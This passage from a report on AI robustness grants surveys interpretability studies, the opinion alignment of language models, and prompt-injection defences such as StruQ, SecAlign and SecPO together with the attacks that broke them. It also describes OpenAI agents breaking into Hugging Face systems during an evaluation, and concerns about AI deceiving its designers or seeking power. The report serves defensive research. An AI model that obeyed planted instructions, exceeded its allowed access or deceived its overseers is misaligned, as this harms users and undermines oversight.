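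Participants understood feature visualisations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than those from the ordinary version. This result is the most direct connection between these experiments and the robustness research named in Brendel's grant. Of the other models, only GoogLeNet did about as well as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Even for the robust model, photographs helped participants much more than feature visualisations did.

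The result is strong for models of the sizes tested, but the largest vision model at the time, which its developers had not released, had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest in the study. Brendel's group thought that adding bigger models was unlikely to change the result, but this was a guess based on the trend.

The researchers also made the task harder for two of the models. In the standard version, the two test photographs were the ones in ImageNet that the unit responded to most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. Participants had learned to recognise the images that a unit responded to most strongly, but this told them little about how it responded to other images.

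### From one unit to a whole network

A perfect score on these tasks would show only that someone can predict one unit's response. A classifier's answer depends on many units acting together, and the participants never had to work out how one unit affects another or the final label. A person could score well by matching colours and textures without knowing why the network mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

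The tasks also assume that single units are the right thing to study. A network may instead represent a pattern through a combination of units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Participants usually beat chance, so single units carry some meaning, but the researchers acknowledged that this doesn't rule out representation through combinations of units.

The group estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures of interpretability. In their own first attempts, they tried to predict how interpretable a unit is from how concentrated or rare its activations are, but found no useful relationship.

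### Turning opinion polls into a test

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which raises the question of whose views the models pick up. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to survey questions with Americans' answers to the same questions. The acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy with supporting Santurkar throughout the project.

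The test works as follows:

1. Take multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The researchers used 1,498 questions from 15 polls, on subjects from gun ownership to privacy.
2. Give a model the question with lettered answers, and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text.
3. Set aside the option of refusing to answer, and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%.
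4. Compare the result with the answers of all respondents and of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, religion and income.

Most of the answers are ordered, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a model one step away from a group should score better than one three steps away. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of answer shares into the other.

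Here is an example with invented figures:

| Answer | Group (invented) | Model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 20% | 60% |
| A fair amount | 35% | 30% |
| Not much | 30% | 10% |
| Not at all | 15% | 0% |

The model has 40% too much on the first answer, so move that to the second. The second now has 70% and needs only 35%, so move 35% to the third. The third now has 45% and needs 30%, so move 15% to the last. The distance is:

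$$W = 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.90$$

With four answers, the greatest possible distance is three steps. The score for this question is therefore 1 − 0.90/3 = 0.70. The full measure averages such scores over all the questions in a set Q, where N is the number of answers to each:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

A model can get a high score without sharing people's opinions. In the invented example, a model that gave each answer a probability of 25% would score 0.93, although it had no preference among the answers.

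### Whose answers the models matched

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The table shows some scores for two OpenAI models: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and the later text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
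| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The later model matched all these groups less well, and its best matches moved towards liberal and highly educated people. Human feedback may not be the only cause, since the two models differed in other ways.

Santurkar and colleagues reported that all nine models poorly matched people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. But davinci's worst match was with Orthodox Christians, at 0.752, and text-davinci-003's was with very conservative people. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier project were 65 or over. This might explain why some models matched older people poorly, but not the models trained without such ratings.

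Each of the 60 human groups was closer to the general public in its opinions than any model was. On most topics, the models disagreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans disagree with each other on climate change.

text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, while real Democrats' opinions of him vary more. A test that recorded only the most likely answer would have made the model look like a good match for Democrats.

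In a test with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's. The models still matched some groups better than others.

### Whether the answers survive a change of format

The main criticism of such tests is that a model's answer may depend on how the question is presented. Santurkar and her colleagues checked this by shuffling the answer choices. Text-davinci-002's score for matching moderates fell from 0.763 to 0.713, a larger difference than the original 0.033 gap between the political groups it matched best and worst. But liberals were still the best match and very conservative people the worst, so the ranking of groups was more reliable than the scores.

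Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made a stronger objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), using questions from the American Community Survey. After they corrected for models' bias toward certain answer positions and letters, the answers "trend towards uniformly random survey responses", as quoted in *GYROval* (2026). If that is right, some models have no stable opinions to measure. It could also explain why ada, the smallest of Santurkar's nine models, had the highest score with moderates, since evenly spread answers can score well.

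Later work found similar problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged the reliability of survey-based tests of cultural values by varying the question format, such as by reversing the scale or asking for the answer's full text instead of its number. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. By Santurkar's measure, a shift of that size would mean that the model's answers before and after the reversal scored at most 0.80 against each other, roughly what davinci scored against many human groups. The researchers suspected that the model's small size, about 3.5 billion parameters, was partly to blame.

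A model's answers can also depend on how a question is written. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". Averaging over 6 to 20 versions of each question made the results more stable. For questions about amounts, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that a model's answers bunched around certain numbers when it had to choose from a list, and spread more smoothly when it could give any number from 0 to 100. The model's average answer was too low in both formats.

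Some evidence suggests that models' answers are more consistent than they seem. *GYROval* cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) cites work from 2025 that traced much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts to rigid scoring rules rather than to the answers themselves. That work used questions with correct answers, so its findings may not apply to opinions.

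A recent test with a much newer model suggests that question format does not fully explain the gap between models' answers and people's. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol answered policy questions in the role of many different citizens. On seven questions, its answers differed from the public's by an average of 31 points with the original answer order, 33 with a shuffled order and 29 when it had to choose between two positions. On housing, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put the supply of dedicated housing among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real respondents.

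## Securing language models against hostile input

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through most of the three-year grants, and several recipients turned from image classifiers to language models. An attack on a language model can produce dangerous advice or, if the model controls other software, a harmful action, whereas an attack on a classifier produces a wrong label.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides the attack in material that the model reads. In 2023 Kolter and his co-authors showed that software could automatically bypass the safety training of chat models.

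### DecodingTrust

Song helped write *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes it as one of the first broad evaluations of privately owned models. It measured:

- toxic language
- stereotypes
- adversarial robustness
- performance on unfamiliar inputs
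- resistance to misleading examples in the prompt
- privacy
- machine ethics
- fairness

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was more vulnerable to prompts designed to make the models break their rules. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 may follow instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If so, skill at following instructions makes a model both more useful and easier to misuse, and a developer who looked only at standard tests would miss the problem.

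### Separating instructions from data

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Is this email trying to sell me something? Answer yes or no." The email is a sales pitch, and its last line is a command to ignore earlier instructions and answer "no". An ordinary language model receives the question and the email as one piece of text, so it may follow that command. A wrong answer does little harm here, but the same trick could do much more harm if the assistant can send messages or delete files.

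*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a project from Wagner's group, compared this weakness to an old fault in the telephone network. The network once carried callers' voices and its own control signals on the same line, so people could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the phone. Engineers fixed the fault by giving the control signals a separate channel.

StruQ does something similar for language models. A program in front of the model puts reserved markers around the user's instruction and the outside data. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The researchers then train the model to respect the boundary:

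1. Take a public collection of instructions and good answers, in which many of the instructions come with data to work on.
2. Leave about half of the examples unchanged, so that the model stays useful.
3. In the others, insert an instruction from a different example into the data, if there is any.
4. Train the model to give the answer to the original instruction and ignore the inserted one.

The inserted instructions can be harmless, because the model should ignore every instruction in the data.

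Chen and colleagues tried to make two models print the word "Hacked" while working on 208 ordinary tasks. The attack success rate is the share of tasks on which this worked:

| Attack | Llama, no defence | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, no defence | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Search by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
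| Search using the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Models defended with StruQ remained about as useful as before. StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, some of which resembled its training examples, but automated searches still found many attacks that worked. The researchers acknowledged that the defense was not fully secure.

### Training a model to prefer the safe response

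Chen, Chaudhuri, Wagner and colleagues (2024) blamed StruQ's weakness on its training objective in *SecAlign*. StruQ raises the probability of the safe response but does not directly lower the probability of the unsafe one. That works for a classifier with ten labels, because raising one label's probability leaves less for the other nine. A language model has far more possible outputs. If it chooses from 50,000 word pieces at each step, there are about 10 to the power 47 possible responses of ten pieces, so a safe response can become more likely while the probability of a particular unsafe one hardly changes.

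SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses. In the email example, "yes" is the safe response and "no" is the unsafe one. The loss is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the input with the planted instruction, y_w is the safe response and y_l is the unsafe one. The probabilities π_θ come from the model being trained, and π₀ from a copy saved before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how much changes in the probabilities count.

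Suppose the original model answers "yes" with probability 20% and "no" with probability 80%. The loss starts at 0.69. If training raises "yes" to 90% and lowers "no" to 1%, the loss falls to 0.44. Lowering "no" to 0.01%, with "yes" still at 90%, reduces the loss to 0.30. StruQ's loss would be 0.11 in both of the last two cases because it depends only on the probability of "yes".

The pairs cost almost nothing to make. The planted instruction comes from another training example that already has an answer, so that answer can serve as the unsafe response. Under the strongest attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, the success rates were:

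| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The researchers thought that defending language models against prompt injection might turn out to be easier than defending classifiers against adversarial examples.

### Tests with other tasks

Song helped re-test both defences. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the original tests had relied mainly on one planted instruction, to print "Hacked". They downloaded the published Llama models and tried a wider range of tasks, both as the user's request and as the planted instruction:

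| Measure, from 0 to 1 | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task, seven language tasks, no attack | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| User's task, knowledge questions, no attack | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Planted task, seven language tasks, gradient search | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Planted task, seven language tasks, search adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Planted task, knowledge questions, gradient search | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
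| Planted task, knowledge questions, search adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

SecAlign still gave some protection, but much less than it first appeared to. The gradient searches are slow, so Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the knowledge questions. The resulting figures are rough, but a rise from 8% to 72% or more is too large to be sampling error.

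Jia and his co-authors also found a loss of usefulness that the original studies had not shown. Those studies had compared the defended and undefended models with an older, weaker model, which both beat easily. In a direct comparison, an automated judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended model's only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36% of the time. Equally good models would score 50%.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss when they applied SecAlign to a model with 70 billion parameters. Their paper, *Meta-SecAlign*, also credits Open Philanthropy. They used AgentDojo, a test in which a model carries out office tasks with tools such as email and file readers. Without an attack, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

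The researchers traced much of the trouble to a shortcut the model learned in training. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request. For example, when the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned nothing.

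Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also trains the model on its own earlier answers, because training on an older model's answers had changed its style. The defended model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the test's standard attack succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% for the undefended model. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the defended model completed more tasks than the undefended one, and the other models they tested showed no such gain.

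In the same study, newer commercial models were not consistently safer than older ones. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 52.6% of cases on a general test, compared with 37.4% for the older GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, however, the rate was 0.2% for GPT-5 and 20.4% for GPT-4o.

### Circuit breakers

Kolter helped develop circuit breakers, a defence against jailbreaks described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves little protection if an attacker gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers instead interfere with the internal processing that would produce the harmful answer.

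Each layer of a language model converts text into long lists of numbers called representations. The cosine of the angle between two representations measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Circuit-breaker training rotates the representations of harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those of ordinary text close to theirs. For example, changing (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) gives a cosine of 0.8, and changing it to (0, 1) gives 0. A large enough rotation should leave the later layers without the information they need to complete the harmful answer.

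The researchers compared a Llama model before and after training and found that its representations of harmful text had changed as intended. A monitoring program can also detect the change, so a chat service could stop the answer and tell the user why. The researchers normally trained the model to keep its existing refusals as well as its ordinary answers, but when they left out the refusals, the model became more robust and less capable.

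A month later, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a few simple changes to an existing attack broke the defence in 100% of cases. The attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which someone typing into a chat service can't do. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not apply directly to more realistic attackers, but it undermined the developers' claim of high robustness to this kind of attack.

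### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and found that none withstood a determined attacker. Automated attacks made of ordinary text succeeded in every case tried against circuit breakers and StruQ. Against Meta-SecAlign, they succeeded in 96% of cases on AgentDojo, compared with about 2% for the standard attack.

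The study's main contributors included Carlini, Tramèr and Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped develop StruQ. The results are more convincing because Sitawarin was helping to break his own defence.

The other defences included warnings in the prompt, separate programs that look for suspicious text, and hidden checks. One hidden check, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. This is why a defence should not depend on secrecy, a rule long familiar in image research.

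The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants, because a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also gave their automated attacks plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. An occasional attacker would probably succeed less often.

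### Defences in 2026

Wagner's group published two stronger defences in 2026. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) addresses responses that answer the user but also obey the planted instruction. It gives the model feedback on each word or piece of a word, whereas SecAlign scores a response as a whole and so doesn't identify which part was wrong.

The model in training writes a response to an input containing a planted instruction. The original model then reads a clean version of the input, and the researchers check how likely it would have been to write each piece. The score for piece z_t is:

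$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid \text{clean input}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked input})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the pieces already written. Suppose the model in training gives a piece a probability of 50%. If the original model gives it 60%, the score is +0.18, and training makes the piece slightly more likely. If the original model gives it 0.1%, because only the planted instruction called for it, the score is −6.2, and training makes the piece much less likely.

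Peng and colleagues tested a model with 27 billion parameters against PISmith, an automated attack that adapts to each defence. The attack succeeded in 97.9% of cases with no defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. A weaker adaptive attack had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in only 5.5% of cases, so even an adaptive test can overstate a defence's strength if the attack is too weak.

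*SecPO* goes further by using full adversarial training. For each training example, one language model generates new versions of the planted instruction, and another scores how well they work against the latest version of the model being trained. After 240 attempts, that model is trained on the best one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took 18 hours on 16 processors, or 288 processor-hours. The 2017 CIFAR-10 training took about 96 processor-hours on much slower hardware.

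The researchers also changed SecAlign's loss. The original version discourages the model from moving too far from the undefended model's behaviour under attack, which is the behaviour the defence is supposed to remove. SecPO compares it with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean input instead. The main results for the 27-billion-parameter model are:

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
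|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The model's average score on six tests of usefulness hardly changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%. SecPO also did fairly well when the planted instruction resembled the user's task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis during a medical consultation. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign.

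These are the largest improvements so far, but the figures come from the developers, and StruQ and SecAlign had also looked much better in their developers' tests. The main SecPO tests assume that the attacker can't see the model's parameters, whereas the earlier tests of StruQ and SecAlign included attackers who could. This assumption is reasonable for a commercial service, but less so for a model that anyone can download, such as SecPO's.

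A success rate of 8.8% is also high for an assistant that handles private messages. If an attacker targets 30 unrelated tasks and each attack has an 8.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is:

$$1 - 0.912^{30} \approx 94\%$$

Developers therefore still need to limit what an assistant can do without a person's approval, even if they use the best of these defences.

### Robust image encoders

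Many language models can also take pictures as input. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two publicly available examples, use CLIP's image network as an encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model can use. A small change to the picture can distort those numbers and make the language model describe something that isn't there.

In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Hein's group retrained the encoder to keep the numbers stable. An earlier method, TeCoA, had used labelled ImageNet pictures, and according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) this made the encoder fit its training task too closely. The new method, FARE, needs no labels:

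$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here φ₀(x) is the original encoder's output for an unaltered picture, and φ_θ(x + δ) is the new encoder's output for an altered one. This is the 2017 objective of Mądry and his colleagues, except that it uses distance from the original output instead of classification error.

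Hein's group trained versions of the encoder to withstand changes of up to 2/255 and 4/255 per colour value. Because the new encoder's output stays close to the original's, developers can put it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. In the group's example, LLaVA with the 4/255 encoder resisted an attack and still gave a good answer.

The method doesn't address every image-based attack. A photograph of a sign with instructions on it may contain no small, hidden change, so a robust encoder could pass the instructions on perfectly, and the language model itself would have to ignore them. Meta-SecAlign failed against a recent image-based attack, while the *SecPO* model resisted such attacks even though it was trained only on text.

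### What carried over from image research

FARE shows that the minimax approach of adversarial training could carry over quite directly when the input was a picture. For text, researchers kept the general idea but at first left out the search for the worst input. In the SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues compared their method with the objective of Mądry and his colleagues and explained that they had replaced the inner maximum with simple attacks prepared in advance. The available search methods were too slow for training, even with a budget of hundreds of processor-hours. Searching is harder with text because words, unlike colour values, can't change gradually.

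Later results suggest that leaving out the search weakened the defenses. Nasr and colleagues argued in 2025 that image models had gained meaningful robustness only from training that searched for attacks inside the loop, not from training on fixed or weak attacks. *SecPO* restored the search a year later. Its developers reported that this change alone cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5, and that the new loss cut them further.

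However, one of its results doesn't quite fit the lesson from images. The researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of attacks they had found while training the smaller model, and it still resisted most of the new attacks. For language models, the strength of the training attacks may matter more than whether they are created afresh for each model. If other researchers confirm this, developers could share the work of finding attacks.

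The small-change limit used for images, such as 8/255 per pixel, did not carry over to text. A prompt-injection attacker can write anything in the data, so there is no obvious way to apply a proof like randomised smoothing. StruQ's marker system guarantees that data can't contain the real markers, but the model may still follow instructions in the data, and the successful attacks exploited this.

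Researchers already knew from work on images that they should test defences with adaptive attacks, but many stopped doing so when they moved to language models. Nasr and colleagues judged that testing of language model defences in 2025 was worse than testing of image defences had been a decade earlier. StruQ was a partial exception, since it included attacks designed against its own filter and reported that the gradient search succeeded 58% of the time. Most of the people who brought back the stricter standard, including Carlini, Tramèr and Sitawarin, came from image research.

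Language models also need some kinds of testing that image classifiers did not. Simple programs find harmful changes to images far better than people do, but people still find attacks on language models that programs miss. It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model worked. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a common test of prompt injection checks whether a particular word appears in the response. *SecPO* reports that a manual review of 1,024 responses found 67 that this check had wrongly counted as successful attacks, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate".

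## Where the recipients went and what the funder supported next

By October 2026, two of the twelve recipients had prominent safety roles at OpenAI. Aleksander Mądry was returning to work on the risks of its most capable models, and Zico Kolter chaired the board committee that oversees its safety decisions. Their grants totaled $1,760,000, about a third of the money. Open Philanthropy made several more robustness grants but put much more money into other kinds of AI safety research.

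### Mądry at OpenAI

Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He led its Preparedness team, which the company set up that year to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological threats and systems acting more autonomously. In mid-2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. Kaur and Biswas reported in *OpenAI confie un nouveau projet à Madry* that chief executive Sam Altman called the new work a very important research project, and that two other executives took over the Preparedness team. Neither report says how much of the research concerned safety.

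He left in May 2026, saying he wanted to build what should come next in how businesses make decisions and operate. He announced his return in a post of 19 October, which appears in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He wrote that his departure had become "more of a sabbatical", that AI progress had since entered a different phase, and that solving the safety problems of more capable AI now had to be a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked him to come back for a much broader job than the research Open Philanthropy had funded. He would work on the pace and consequences of AI progress and how they should shape the company's strategy.

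Mądry was on leave from MIT but still a professor there, so there was no obvious reason for his grant to move with him. He left OpenAI in May 2026 after almost three years, so he joined after May 2023. His three-year grant began in January or February 2021, so at most about nine months of it remained when he joined. At an even rate of spending, that would be no more than $360,000. His laboratory also kept publishing, and *ContextCite* appeared roughly a year after he joined OpenAI.

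### Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

Kolter kept his post at Carnegie Mellon, where he heads the Machine Learning Department. OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August 2024 that he had joined its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The announcement cited as qualifications his work on models with guaranteed robustness and his team's 2023 discovery of automated ways to bypass chat models' safeguards. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* described the committee's job as making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all OpenAI projects.

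Kolter also has commercial roles. Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists him as a co-founder and chief technical adviser of the security company Gray Swan AI and as chief expert at Bosch.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure so that a nonprofit foundation now controls a for-profit company. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the change. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all of the company's board meetings. Altman had left the committee in 2024, which observers took as a step towards independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, thought Kolter was a good choice,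 but said it was too early to know whether the commitments would matter in practice or would "just be the words on paper".

Accounts of the committee's power differ. O'Brien wrote that it can halt a release. Kolter described a milder power, to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relayed a report by the news site TechCrunch that the committee has the final say on releases. A committee with the final say could stop a release itself, whereas one with "oversight" might only review what the leadership had already decided. The framework doesn't settle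 what happens when the committee and the leadership disagree.

Several decisions in 2026 could have tested this. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then came a series of pauses and releases:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, wherever it did not meet stricter security controls |
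| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | Said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

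OpenAI explained the August decisions and the September release in four 2026 documents: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*. None of them mentions Kolter or the committee. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and did not mention the committee either.

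Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. In 2025 he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. No public record shows whether he pressed for the pauses, approved them or was simply told about them, so he has no documented part in any of the six decisions.

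Kolter's expertise was relevant to them, as he had helped to develop both attacks on chat models and a defence against such attacks. Part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was that, in the company's own jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch misuse that the model did not refuse.

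He was still the committee's chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. On joining, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

### The other recipients

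Only Mądry's and Kolter's posts are confirmed as of 2026. Aditi Raghunathan had moved from a postdoctoral position at Berkeley to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon by the time of her second Open Philanthropy grant. Cihang Xie was still running a laboratory at Santa Cruz in January 2023. David Wagner's group published defences against prompt injection in 2026, and Matthias Hein and Wieland Brendel were publishing robustness research in 2025. The current posts of Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar, Ludwig Schmidt, Dawn Song and Robin Jia are unconfirmed.

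Careers are the first evidence to check for whether the grants brought people into AI safety. The most useful careers to trace would be those of the students and postdoctoral researchers whose salaries the grants paid, since Mądry and Kolter were already well-known professors before 2021. Open Philanthropy did not publish the names of these students and researchers, so an outsider would have to identify them from laboratory pages and papers.

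### When a grant holder moved

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over three years for Chaowei Xiao's robustness research at Arizona State University. According to a note added in March 2024 to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University*, he had recently moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the remaining $180,707 had gone there too.

Arizona State had therefore used only $19,293, less than 10% of the grant, in up to 19 months. Spending at an even rate for 19 months would have used about $106,000. New professors often need time to recruit students, and a planned move can delay hiring, but the note gives no reason for the low spending. Estimates that assume even spending, including the $360,000 for Mądry and the $477,000 for the year before *Datamodels*, may be wrong because a laboratory may spend very little in its first year and most of the money near the end.

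Open Philanthropy does not seem to have recorded what happened to Raghunathan's 2021 grant when she left Berkeley. It later revised the recorded amount, possibly because her move left some of the money unspent, but the change could also have been an ordinary correction.

### The 2021 call for proposals

In October 2021, the month of Schmidt's grant, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for a different set of projects. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over as much as two years for work with deep learning systems, which are built from large neural networks. Anyone could apply, whether or not they worked at a university. The call named four research directions:

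- measuring and forecasting risks
- better ways to train AI systems with human feedback
- interpretability
- truthful and honest AI

Adversarial robustness was not one of them. Nick Beckstead, who had worked on the grants to Xie and Brendel, wrote the call's account of the risks with his colleague Asya Bergal. They were worried about a different kind of failure, in which AI systems more capable than people would acquire undesirable objectives and then seek and keep power in ways nobody had intended. They added that these views might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole.

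Beckstead and Bergal described four ways in which training on human feedback could go wrong. People might be unable to judge very complex behaviour. A system might learn to deceive the people judging it. It might behave well in training but pursue a bad objective in unfamiliar situations, which they called "competent misgeneralization". Or it might behave well in training so that its developers would deploy it.

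Competent misgeneralisation begins with distribution shift, which several robustness recipients studied. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon has become worse at its job, whereas a system with competent misgeneralisation is as skilled as before but uses the skill for the wrong purpose. A test that measures only accuracy could therefore miss the problem. In deliberate deception, the attacker is also different. Robustness researchers usually imagine a person trying to fool a model, but Beckstead and Bergal described an "adversarial relationship between the system and its designers".

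Open Philanthropy was probably still interested in robustness when it issued the call, because it was making robustness grants that same month. It had also just committed over $5 million to the subject, mostly for three years, so the call did not need to cover it again. Some of the recipients' work would have suited the call. Under the interpretability direction, Open Philanthropy sought research on how well detailed explanations of networks scale to larger models. Brendel's group published a study of almost exactly that question in 2023, with money from his robustness grant.

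For this call, Open Philanthropy published application and reporting requirements, which it had not done for the robustness grants. Applicants had to submit a two-to-five-page description of their planned steps, the outcome they hoped for and how that outcome would help prevent the failures described in the call. Open Philanthropy said it would examine that last explanation critically. Successful applicants had to send a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end.

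### Who received the new money

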